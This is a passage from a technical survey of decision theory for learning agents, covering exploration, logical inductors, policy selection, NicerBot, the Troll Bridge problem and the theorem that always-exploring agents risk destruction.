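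Cooperation can break down in the same way. Suppose the agent plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The opponent cooperates with probability *c*, its estimate of how likely the agent is to cooperate. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game between identical programs, so cooperating is worth 2*c* to the agent and defecting is worth 2*c* + 1.

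At *c* = 0.99, the agent gets 1.98 on average from cooperating and 2.98 from an unexpected defection, so it learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this. At *c* = 0.01, defecting brings only 1.02, but cooperating brings even less, 0.02. The agent's defections have led the opponent to stop cooperating, but this happened over many rounds, and within any one round the agent treats the opponent's move as independent of its own.

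### What reinforcement learners settle on

Similar failures occur in learning algorithms with no explicit theory of counterfactuals. Bell and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate each action's value, adjust the estimates towards the rewards they receive, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The rewards in their environments depend on both the agent's action and its policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action.

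In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action the agent will draw from it. If the policy one-boxes with probability *x*, one-boxing earns 10*x* on average and two-boxing earns 10*x* + 5, so two-boxing earns 5 more under every policy. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5*x*, so the best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner converges to a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available to an agent following that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that the probability of it taking the action it estimates to be best approaches 1. If some other action were better under that policy, the learner would eventually discover this by exploring and change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only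 ratifiable policy is always to two-box, which earns 5, so the learner cannot converge to the best policy.

The loss can be much greater. In another of their examples, the first action's reward is always 1 higher than the second's, but both rewards fall by 100 times the square of the difference between the probability of taking the first action and one half. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes the first action and gets −24.

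If the learner stops trying some actions after a finite number of rounds, the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes be equally good under its policy. Any policy that always takes the same action satisfies this, including always one-boxing. An agent that happened to settle on one-boxing early and stopped experimenting could keep earning 10. But an agent that settled on the $5 bill could also stay there forever, and the experiments that would rescue it would make the one-boxing agent worse off.

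Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death, who knows its policy, goes where he expects to find the agent. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. But a learner that takes whichever action currently looks better, except for a small chance of exploring, never mixes the two evenly, so it cannot converge. Even if it chose each city equally often overall, it would strongly favour one on any given day, and Death would nearly always go to that city.

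A softmax learner can mix its actions more evenly. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a "temperature". The temperature falls over time, making the choices less random. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time and has an expected reward of about 6.7. They set the temperature at step *n* to *n*^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 steps and counted as converged if the learner's estimated value for Aleppo was 5.5 or more, since always going there would give a reward of only 5. They tested a range of cooling rates with 20,000 runs each, and used 510,000 runs for each of the more closely spaced rates between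 α = 0.5 and α = 0.55. The learner converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough, with a distinct kink in the success rate at α = 0.5.

Slow cooling isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy mixes them evenly, but a softmax learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

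Bell and colleagues also tried a form of rock, paper, scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. An agent that always played rock would draw every round. But when a learner that mostly plays rock experiments with paper, it wins, so it switches to paper, and later to scissors for the same reason. In five runs with 1% exploration, the learner kept shifting between moves, and each cycle lasted longer than the one before. They believe that neither this learner nor a slowly cooling softmax learner ever settles in this game, but they have not proved it.

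These results depend on the predictor knowing the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its draw. If the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, this becomes an ordinary learning problem, and a standard learner can discover that one-boxing pays more. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI systems, because someone with a program's source code may know its probabilities without being able to predict its pseudorandom choices.

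A learner could also assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest conditional expectation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares policies directly. With $1 in the small box and up to $10 in the big one, the agent one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%. At 90% accuracy, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. But the agent started with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. A policy learner without that information would have to try each policy long enough for the predictor to respond to it.

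### Exploring less and less often

The learners in these theorems can explore less and less over time while still trying every action infinitely often. This is harder to arrange for a logical inductor, because a hostile trader can choose the rounds in which it bets. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), a post presenting an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, requires the agent to explore often enough to bankrupt any trader that keeps making a good action look bad. The agent's probability of exploring must also fall to zero, so that the loss from exploring disappears in the long run, at least if no action does lasting harm.

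If the agent explores in round *n* with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the probabilities add up to 1, so it explores only about once in total, and a rich trader can survive that little exploration. A probability of 1/*n* works better, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though slowly. The agent explores about 7 times in the first thousand rounds and 14 times in the first million.

But a trader can get around this by interfering only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In the *k*th of these rounds, the agent explores with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and these probabilities again add up to 1. If the decisions in those rounds matter most, the agent can get them wrong forever. If a low price triggers the exploration, as in the rules above, a second trader can prevent it entirely by keeping the price just above the threshold in those rounds. This costs only a limited amount because the prices shrink so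 quickly.

The solution is to spread the exploration over every set of rounds that a trader could pick out. The agent gives each efficiently computable set *X* a positive weight *p*(*X*), with the weights adding up to 1, and explores in round *n* with probability

Σ_X *p*(*X*) · *X*ₙ,

where *X*ₙ is 1/*k* if *n* is the *k*th member of *X*, and 0 if *n* is not in *X*. Suppose the powers of two have a weight of 0.01. In round 1,048,576, the twentieth in that set, the agent explores with probability at least 0.01/20, or 1 in 2,000, compared with about one in a million under the simpler rule. Within each set, the probabilities add up to at least *p*(*X*) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no limit. Yet the overall probability still falls to zero, because every term does. Sets that are too hard to compute don't matter, since no trader in the market can identify them either.

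*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) points out a gap in the obvious proof that this works. The proof uses a trader who sells shares in "the agent explores this round". At a price of 1/*n* in round *n*, selling one share a round would bring in about $14 over a million rounds. If the agent eventually stopped exploring, the trader's profit would grow without limit, which can't happen in a logical inductor, so by this argument the agent must explore infinitely often.

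The argument fails when the market takes a long time to learn whether the agent explored. If the trader sells a share every round, it may have to pay $1 on each unsettled share, so its possible debt has no limit. It could instead wait for each share to settle before selling another. But if the waiting time keeps doubling, it sells only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and never collects more than $2 in total. Neither strategy counts as exploiting the market, so the contradiction disappears.

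According to a later update to the post, this is not a serious problem, because it is enough to have some easily computed sequence of rounds in which the market learns each result by roughly the time the next round in the sequence comes up. The weighted scheme gives this sequence its own share of exploration. A trader who sells shares only in these rounds has few unsettled at once, and the trader's income would still grow without limit if the agent stopped exploring.

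Density-zero exploration reduces the payoff lost by experimenting without changing what the experiments measure. When the payoff rewards being predicted to take the $5, the agent still finds in every experiment that taking the $10 adds 5, and it ends up taking the $10. Its average payoff then falls slightly further, from 10.95 to 10, because the market no longer assigns a 1% probability to it taking the $5.

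## Exploring in ways that others can predict

Random experiments show an agent what happens when it acts unexpectedly. If others respond to what they expect the agent to do, the agent also needs to know what happens when they can predict its action. In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski suggested getting this information directly, by experimenting in ways that other agents can predict.

Predictable exploration could change what the agent learns in Garrabrant's problem, where it takes either $5 or $10 and gets a reward of up to 100 for being predicted to take the $5. If the market correctly predicted every experiment, taking the $5 in an experiment would pay 5 + 100 = 105, and taking the $10 would pay 10 + 0 = 10. The agent would learn that reliably taking the $5 is worth far more, which it never learned from unpredictable experiments.

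Demski saw two obstacles. The agent uses the same market to estimate its payoffs, so if the market predicts that the agent will experiment by taking the $5, it assigns almost zero probability to taking the $10. The conditional expectation for taking the $10 is then undefined or unreliable, which exploration was supposed to prevent.

The other obstacle arises in games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who sees that the agent is about to cooperate can defect, which leaves the agent with 0. If the agent predictably defects, it gets 1, so it learns to defect. In Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city the agent predictably chooses, so both cities seem worth 0. Choosing by an unforeseeable coin toss would be worth 5, but the agent never tests this if it experiments only with single predictable actions.

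### Deciding from an earlier market

To deal with the first obstacle, Demski has the agent decide using prices from an earlier stage of the logical inductor. The experiments still depend on a pseudorandom calculation, but it only has to be too hard for that early stage. Every option then has a positive probability when the agent chooses. A predictor that calculates for longer can work out which experiment the agent will run and respond to it.

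Used alone, this would just make the agent less informed. Demski therefore has the early stage choose a policy, which tells the agent how to act on the prices of the later, better-informed market. He gave a fuller version in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). In round *n*, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to an early stage *f*(*n*). If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, for example, the early stage for round 1,000,000 is about 20.
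2. It uses the early prices to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list, and selects the best one. Occasionally it selects a policy at random instead.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage *n* and takes the action that the policy prescribes for the new prices.

Step 2 works like the later version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, but uses the early market's expectations instead of the agent's prior. The list of policies has to grow so that good ones eventually appear on it. If it grew too fast, the agent would keep selecting policies whose payoffs the market had overestimated. Demski expects slow enough growth to prevent this, because a trader could then profit by betting that the top-ranked policies will do worse than their prices imply.

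The two-stage agent one-boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor, the problem in which an agent that explored at random learned to two-box. This requires the predictor to run for longer than the early stage, though it can still be much weaker than the full agent. The predictor can then repeat the early calculation, see which policy the agent selected and predict accordingly. When the agent tries a policy of two-boxing, the predictor expects it, so the agent gets about $1,000 instead of the $991,000 it would have got by surprising the predictor. A policy of one-boxing gets it about $1,000,000.

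A policy could also mix the two actions. If it one-boxes with probability *x*, it earns $1,000,000 × *x* + $1,000 × (1 − *x*) on average, which is highest when *x* is 1. Demski considers another predictor that fills the box completely if one-boxing is at least 95% likely. The agent would then choose a policy that one-boxes just over 95% of the time, for an average of about $1,000,050.

This depends on the early market learning to trust a predictor more powerful than itself. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why an agent that reasons by proof can't easily do the same. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it can prove, from stronger axioms than the agent's, that the agent will one-box. The agent would have to stop thinking early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no mistakes. The commenter thought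 it very unlikely that any moment meets both conditions, but that there probably is one for a market, which can trust the predictor without checking every proof.

### NicerBot

Choosing among policies also helps with the second obstacle, because an agent can predictably adopt a policy whose actions depend on the other player. Demski's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is NicerBot, which cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to.

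Suppose NicerBot adds five percentage points and estimates its opponent correctly. With the payoffs used earlier, each player's expected payoff is 1 plus twice the other player's probability of cooperating, minus its own.

| Opponent cooperates | NicerBot cooperates | Opponent's payoff | NicerBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 100% | 2.05 | 1.90 |
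| 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

For each extra percentage point of cooperation, the opponent gives up 0.01 and gets 0.02 back, until NicerBot reaches 100%. An opponent that understands this cooperates at least 95% of the time. The agent finds that its experiments with NicerBot yield roughly 1.90, compared with 1 from mutual defection, and starts using NicerBot in ordinary rounds too.

When two NicerBots meet, the extra five points keep raising their estimates of each other, from 50% to 55% to 60% and so on, until both always cooperate. Without the extra points, two players who copied each other exactly could remain at any shared probability, including zero. Full cooperation isn't quite an equilibrium, because an opponent does slightly better by stopping at 95%, as the table shows. Demski suggests only that play might stay near full cooperation.

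Some opponents don't respond in the way the agent prefers. An agent that learns from unpredictable experiments defects against NicerBot, just as it did against the imitator in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. NicerBot ends up slightly worse off than if it had defected too.

A more sophisticated opponent might defect against NicerBot on purpose. Demski imagines this opponent holding out for "NicerBot++", which cooperates with a much higher probability than its opponent does. If NicerBot++ adds 40 percentage points to its opponent's probability of cooperating, an opponent who cooperates 60% of the time gets 2.40 and the agent gets 1.20.

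If the opponent cooperates only when it sees NicerBot++, the agent's experiments will yield payoffs of 0.95 for NicerBot, 1 for always defecting and 1.20 for NicerBot++. The agent therefore learns to accept the worse terms. The opponent loses 0.95 in each round that it refuses to cooperate with NicerBot, but gains 0.35 in each later round with NicerBot++, so it makes up the loss from a refusal in about three rounds. The agent's estimates are accurate in the sense that they match what each policy earns against this opponent, but the opponent chose its responses to influence what the agent would learn.

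Demski initially set this problem aside and hoped for incremental progress. In 2019, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* concluded that further conceptual breakthroughs were needed before an agent could hope to induce others to cooperate by selecting a policy, as updateless decision theory (UDT) does.

### How early the first stage should be

The two-stage agent needs a first stage that is informed enough to judge policies but doesn't yet know certain facts. Counterfactual mugging illustrates the conflict between these requirements. In one version, a predictor checks whether a distant digit of π is odd or even. If it is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd.

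If an early market can't compute the digit, it assigns a policy of paying an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so the agent selects that policy. If the early market can compute the digit and the digit is odd, paying looks like a loss of $100. A function *f* that grows more slowly makes the agent pay in more such cases. But the agent then selects policies using cruder beliefs and takes longer to learn sensible ones.

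In some problems the agent would need to be ignorant of very basic facts. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent would prefer not to plant them, but doing so is better for it than never existing. To correctly value a policy of planting flowers, the agent must not yet know in the first stage that it exists. An agent whose starting axioms describe itself, or that has already received sense data, may learn this too soon.

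In the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo suggested adding an earlier stage to decide how the first stage chooses. Martín Soto replied that extra levels can help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off. In his view, an early market is chaotic because it has not yet updated on enough information, while a late one has updated on too much. Choosing the right moment in every problem would require knowing in advance which information to use, so he considers the general problem unsolvable. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to ignore. He had earlier written that he would be surprised if there were a principled solution, but also if there were nothing formal to say.

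Demski concludes that there is no single correct set of counterfactuals for the agent to discover. Each stage of the market produces its own estimates of what would happen under each choice. In Agent Simulates Predictor, if a stage runs before the predictor, the prediction varies with the policy in its estimates, much as it would under logical dependence. The prediction is fixed in the estimates from a stage that runs after the predictor, as it would be under physical causation. Experience can improve the estimates made at a given stage, but the designer decides which stage's estimates the agent uses.

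### Early experiments with later knowledge

In *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018), Nisan Stiennon tried to use early experiments with an agent that compares single actions instead of choosing a policy. The agent uses the current market to value the action it expects to take. For an action it is almost certain not to take, it uses the prices from an early stage *k*, conditional on the agent exploring. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent values two-boxing at about $1,000 because the predictor foresees the early experiments.

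The early prices leave out whatever the market has learned since. To show why this matters, Stiennon adds a bonus of $1,000,000 for two-boxing if a sentence X is true. The predictor can only give X a 50% chance, but the agent knows whether it is true. If the agent two-boxes whenever X is true and the predictor knows this, the predictor gives one-boxing a 50% chance.

When X is false, one-boxing pays $500,000. Early market prices don't reflect that X is false, so they value an experiment with two-boxing at $1,000 plus half the bonus, or $501,000. The agent therefore two-boxes even though there is no bonus to collect, which contradicts the supposition.

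Stiennon's remedy takes the payoffs from the early market and the probabilities of X from the current one:

E_n(U | *a*) = Σ_x E_k(U | *a*, the agent explores, X = *x*) · P_n(X = *x* | the agent explores).

When X is false, two-boxing is now worth $1,000, so the agent one-boxes and gets $500,000. When X is true, it two-boxes and gets $500,000 + $1,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,501,000. It averages $1,000,500, slightly more than it would earn by always one-boxing.

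This calculation requires X to be independent of the action during early experiments. If X contains information about the action, Stiennon replaces it with Y, a noisy version that is independent of the action but keeps as much of the other information in X as possible. Differential privacy, the study of how to release useful data without revealing private facts, deals with similar problems.

Stiennon later marked the post as having "major flaws". In the post, the noise was meant to maximise what Y reveals about X to someone who already knows the action. According to Stiennon's correction, it should maximise what Y alone reveals about X.

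An example from Nisan's *Counterfactuals thick and thin* illustrates the difference. Someone guesses heads, and a fair coin lands tails. If they had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But if they hold fixed that the guess was wrong, then the coin would have landed heads. Whether the guess was wrong is independent of the guess, and together with the guess it determines how the coin landed. It therefore scores as highly as the coin itself under Stiennon's original criterion. The corrected criterion rules it out because on its own it gives no information about the coin.

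The correction doesn't determine which facts to put into X. Stiennon had assumed that including enough facts would suffice, but later said that much depended on which facts were chosen.

The post also contains a theorem that, for a broad class of problems, some version of this agent does at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. Stiennon's correction applies to this theorem too. Even a repaired version would show only that a suitable market exists. In the proof sketch, a rich trader bets that the agent will take the best constant action, and the bet is self-fulfilling. This trader has the same kind of power as Garrabrant's pessimist, but happens to start with a correct belief. The designer also has to supply the early stage *k* and the noisy variable Y, though Stiennon hoped that traders could eventually work out Y for themselves.

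### A test without a market

Later in 2018, Stiennon replaced the logical inductor with a simpler test. In *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, the agent states a probability distribution over payoffs for every action. The environment then usually takes the action with the highest expected payoff, but occasionally takes an experimental action instead. A good agent earns a high payoff and accurately forecasts the result of the action taken.

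Before answering, the agent receives accurate probabilities describing the problem and its own behaviour, along with an observation that can reveal whether an experiment is coming. An agent that ignores the observation can calculate a conditional expectation for every action, since any action might come up as an experiment, but it wastes useful information. An agent that updates on the observation may learn that no experiment is coming, which gives some actions a probability of zero. This recreates the conflict between early and late markets.

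Stiennon didn't prove any theorems about this environment or show that the required probabilities always exist. Their existence isn't obvious, because they must describe an agent whose behaviour depends on them. One commenter called exploration a hack here, because it only makes the conditional expectations well defined and doesn't gather information for later rounds. Someone who replied agreed but treated this as separate from the problem of counterfactuals.

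A follow-up by Stiennon uses a reflective oracle, an idealized machine that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. It can avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) used these machines as a foundation for game theory, so that an agent could treat other players as ordinary parts of its environment. In Stiennon's version, the oracle lets the agent receive accurate probabilities about itself.

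The payoff now depends on the action and a hidden state. The observation encodes the hidden state and whether there is an experiment, but the agent doesn't know the whole code. Each candidate code implies which experiments share the current round's hidden state. The agent can estimate the payoff of an untaken action from those experiments, so each code gives it a different counterfactual construction. The agent uses the code under which the estimated average payoff is highest.

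Trusting the most optimistic code is less reckless than it may seem, because regularly acting on an overly optimistic prediction can correct it. Suppose there are two equally likely hidden states. A cautious action always gives a reward of 5, while a bold action gives 10 in the first state and 0 in the second. The correct code predicts an average reward of 7.5. A code that confuses the two states' experiments might predict a reward of 10 for the bold action in the second state. But if the agent regularly acted on this prediction, it would usually get 0 there. The probabilities it receives already include those ordinary rounds, which greatly outnumber the experiments, so the code could no longer predict 10.

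Stiennon proves that in ordinary rounds, the agent's estimate for the action it takes is usually accurate. If the environment experiments with probability ε, the error is less than 4√ε times the largest possible payoff, with probability at least 1 − √ε. At ε = 0.01, the error is less than 40% of the largest possible payoff with probability at least 90%. At ε = 0.0001, the figures are 4% and 99%.

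In a second theorem, Stiennon concludes that the agent earns as much as possible, given the forced experiments. The correct code is always one of the candidates, so the chosen code's promised payoff is at least as high as the correct code's, and the agent receives that payoff. Stiennon presents this result as exact, but the accuracy theorem guarantees only that the promised and actual payoffs are close, so the argument appears to support only near-optimality.

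The theorems don't cover the problems that motivated the environment. The hidden state is drawn independently of the agent, and the payoff depends only on that state and the action, so the environment can't include a predictor that responds to how the agent chooses. Stiennon also notes that the agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and wasn't sure how it would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. The agent also doesn't learn its probabilities from experience, as a logical inductor would have to, because the environment supplies them before the agent's first choice.

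## When exploration is punished or cannot be undone

An experiment helps an agent only if its result also holds outside experiments and the agent survives to use it. Neither is certain. In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for the wrong reason. Other environments contain a trap, an action whose harm no later action can undo.

### A troll that punishes experiments

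In the learning version of the problem, from *Musings on Exploration*, an agent gets 0.5 for staying on its own side and 1 for crossing safely. If it crosses only to explore, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose two learners face this bridge every round. Both know that staying has a payoff of 0.5. Each also estimates the payoff of crossing, and after each crossing it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual payoff. Every hundredth round, they experiment by taking the action that currently looks worse. The hopeful learner's first estimate for crossing is 0.8, and the doubtful learner's is 0.4.

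| Rounds played | Hopeful learner's estimate | Doubtful learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The hopeful learner crosses in 99 rounds out of 100 because crossing looks best, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. When this learner experiments, it stays put and gets the 0.5 it expected. The doubtful learner crosses only as an experiment, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. The hopeful learner averages 0.995 a round and the doubtful learner 0.495, yet both become more confident that they are right.

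The doubtful learner's data are accurate, since its next experiment will pay 0, but it wrongly assumes that an ordinary crossing would pay the same. If it kept separate records for experiments and ordinary crossings, the record for ordinary crossings would stay empty, and the learner's estimate for them would stay at 0.4. The troll is the reverse of the predictor that Eisenstat imagined in the repeated Newcomb problem, who filled the box only for experiments.

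*Musings on Exploration* argues that the problem is unfair because a similar troll could defeat almost any method of exploring. Some learners deliberately overestimate the value of actions they have rarely tried. Others add a bonus to an action's value for the information it would provide, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever that bonus is large. Thompson sampling is harder to target because it has no separate exploration rule. The learner picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and takes the best action under that hypothesis. But a commenter pointed out that this choice is still random, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the action the agent ranks highest overall. Even people might never learn to cross if the troll punished anyone who felt like trying something unusual.

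Randomised trials are one of the main ways to find out what causes what, and this troll makes them useless. An agent that cannot run them has little chance of learning the best action, so its failure is weak evidence against its method. *Understanding Trust* supports this conclusion, because Demski and colleagues define a problem as fair if success depends only on how rational the agent is. Punishing an agent for walking east is fair, since it can walk another way, but punishing it for being written in C++ or for the details of how it thinks is not. The troll responds differently to the same crossing depending on the reasoning behind it, so its problem is unfair by this definition.

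A harsher troll could also punish anyone who crosses without a record of safe crossings. The hopeful learner would then fail too, since it would need a safe crossing to start its record. But no agent could do better, so its failure would not show that it reasons badly.

### A proof that crossing is fatal

*Troll Bridge*, a post in which Demski presents results he credits to Eisenstat, gives the full argument for the version discussed earlier, where an optimistic starting estimate doesn't help. A safe crossing pays 10, staying pays 0 and an explosion pays −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is inconsistent (able to prove a contradiction). Almost all mathematicians believe it is consistent. If they are right, the troll never blows up the bridge and anyone can cross safely.

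The agent searches for proofs in arithmetic of each action's payoff, and takes the action with the best payoff it can prove. Here, it crosses if there is a proof in arithmetic that crossing has a payoff of 10, and otherwise stays.

The argument, like the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, relies on Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S.

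Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that arithmetic proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its rule, the agent crosses only if arithmetic proves that crossing pays 10.
4. Arithmetic then proves that crossing pays −10 and that it pays 10. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't cross, so arithmetic proves that it doesn't.
5. Arithmetic can also check the proof that the agent acted on and apply the agent's rule, so it proves that the agent does cross.
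6. Arithmetic has now proved a contradiction, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if S has a proof, then S is true.
8. Arithmetic can prove everything up to step 7, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.

The agent finds this proof and does not cross. Demski's own presentation first assumes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A commenter objected that this is not valid in general. The order above, which Demski uses in later versions of the argument, avoids the problem.

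Staying is reasonable for this agent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent could never prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's reason for staying. The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure. It also reasons as though its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent.

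### Agents that weigh risks

An agent that works with probabilities could be expected to cross if it thought arithmetic was probably consistent. Demski gives such an agent the following rules, in order:

1. If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
2. If the probability of staying is zero, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if they are equal.

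The first two rules are a version of the chicken rule, which keeps every action possible so that the conditional expectations are defined. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The agent is certain of anything it can prove.

The same proof works with small changes. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, and crosses anyway. Its conditional expectation for crossing was −10 and staying yields 0, so crossing didn't look better and the agent must have used the first rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. So if the statement that crossing yields −10 has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it has a proof.

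The size of the loss makes no difference. If the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe crossing was above about one in ten million. The agent still refuses, because the proof has made it certain that crossing would lead to an explosion.

Random exploration doesn't help either. In the version of the problem that includes it, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as an experiment, and the agent can prove that it would cross only as an experiment or because of the chicken rule. Demski states without proof that a logical inductor with random exploration also eventually stops crossing. It might cross for a long time, collecting 10 in ordinary rounds and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and never chooses to cross again. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of what the $10 pays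 could replace an observation the agent had never made, but here a proof overrides many observations and the agent misses out on 10 a round.

An agent without something like the chicken rule can reject a good action because of a spurious proof, but an agent with the rule refuses to cross the bridge.

### The step to block

An agent can cross the bridge if it doesn't calculate its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, as in restrictive counterfactual decision theory. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* says the argument then fails at step 3, or at the matching step in the probabilistic version. That step assumes that a proof that crossing is bad implies the agent had no good reason to cross, but a high counterfactual expectation could still lead the agent to cross after such a proof.

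One commenter on *Troll Bridge* objected that such an agent ignores conclusive evidence, and that a troll could reasonably count this as a bad reason to cross. Demski answered that counterfactuals have to match what happens when the agent takes the action, not what it can deduce about the action beforehand. He added that if a troll punished every departure from deduction, crossing would be a bad idea for everyone and there would be no puzzle. This reply is convincing for the original problem, where the bridge is safe. But as the doubtful learner's experience shows, an agent with basic counterfactuals still needs some safe crossings to learn from.

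Another way to block the proof is to loosen the agent's commitment to logic, so that the agent isn't certain of a statement even after proving it. Demski finds this unprincipled, because tightening that commitment would improve the agent's beliefs by ordinary standards but make its decisions worse.

### Is the agent reasoning badly?

Some readers saw nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. One argued that crossing would mean the agent had in effect proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the agent is right to stay. Demski accepted this description as fair but compared the agent to a chess player who can sacrifice her queen to force checkmate in four moves. She doesn't make the move because she reasons that only poor players give up their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate.

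The commenter replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day could sensibly treat a foolish-looking move as a sign of a bad day. Demski conceded this but maintained that the reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because of the blunders the player expects to follow it. He thought this criticism was stronger against the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish.

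Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent itself should not use this inference to decide, the commenter said, because its choice doesn't cause the inconsistency. Demski agreed. He has called Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", with inconsistency in place of the lesion and crossing in place of smoking. In both problems, an agent that treats its own action as evidence avoids the action because of what it would reveal.

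Stuart, another commenter, pointed out that the proof depends on the agent's default. If the agent crosses whenever it can't prove anything better, it may cross without having proved that crossing yields 10, so step 3 fails. Demski responded by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to control arithmetic, but it still expects an explosion because of a circular argument. Demski had not checked this version in detail. The change also makes the problem less fair, because the new troll responds to how the agent decided, while the original responded only to a fact about arithmetic.

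Other suggestions were for the agent to stop thinking before it finds the proof, or to restore its earlier beliefs afterwards. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. If the agent instead restores its earlier beliefs, suppose someone punishes every action but one, and only if the agent has discovered this scheme. After erasing the discovery, the agent no longer knows which action to take, but still receives the punishment.

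### Why an agent that tries everything is doomed

The troll's explosion makes the agent lose one round, but a trap can make it lose every later round, so it is harder to decide whether to explore at all. *Musings on Exploration* lists firing a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits as experiments nobody should run.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that the danger follows from strong asymptotic optimality, a guarantee that many learning theorists have wanted. An agent has this property if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position with probability 1. The definition does not penalize past mistakes, because an agent in a trap counts as optimal once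 it does as well as any agent could in that trap.

The theorem's one assumption about the actual environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action brings the agent's expected future reward arbitrarily close to 1, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. For example, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

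Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program would not be handicapped by being unable to destroy itself, but a real-world agent would have to lose a great deal of its power before none of its actions could destroy it. They give the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient with a pen has the means to harm themselves.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has pressed a certain button ten times and never presses it again. Imagine another environment that behaves identically until the eleventh press, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee covers it. But an agent that stops at ten presses would never discover that it was in this environment, and would always fall short of the best possible reward. It must therefore press the button an eleventh time and, by the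 same argument, a twelfth. In general, it must try every computable way of behaving, for any number of steps, infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose one of these ways of behaving has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. After 1,000 attempts, the agent's chance of survival is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and it falls towards zero with further attempts. The agent survives forever only if such opportunities eventually stop arising.

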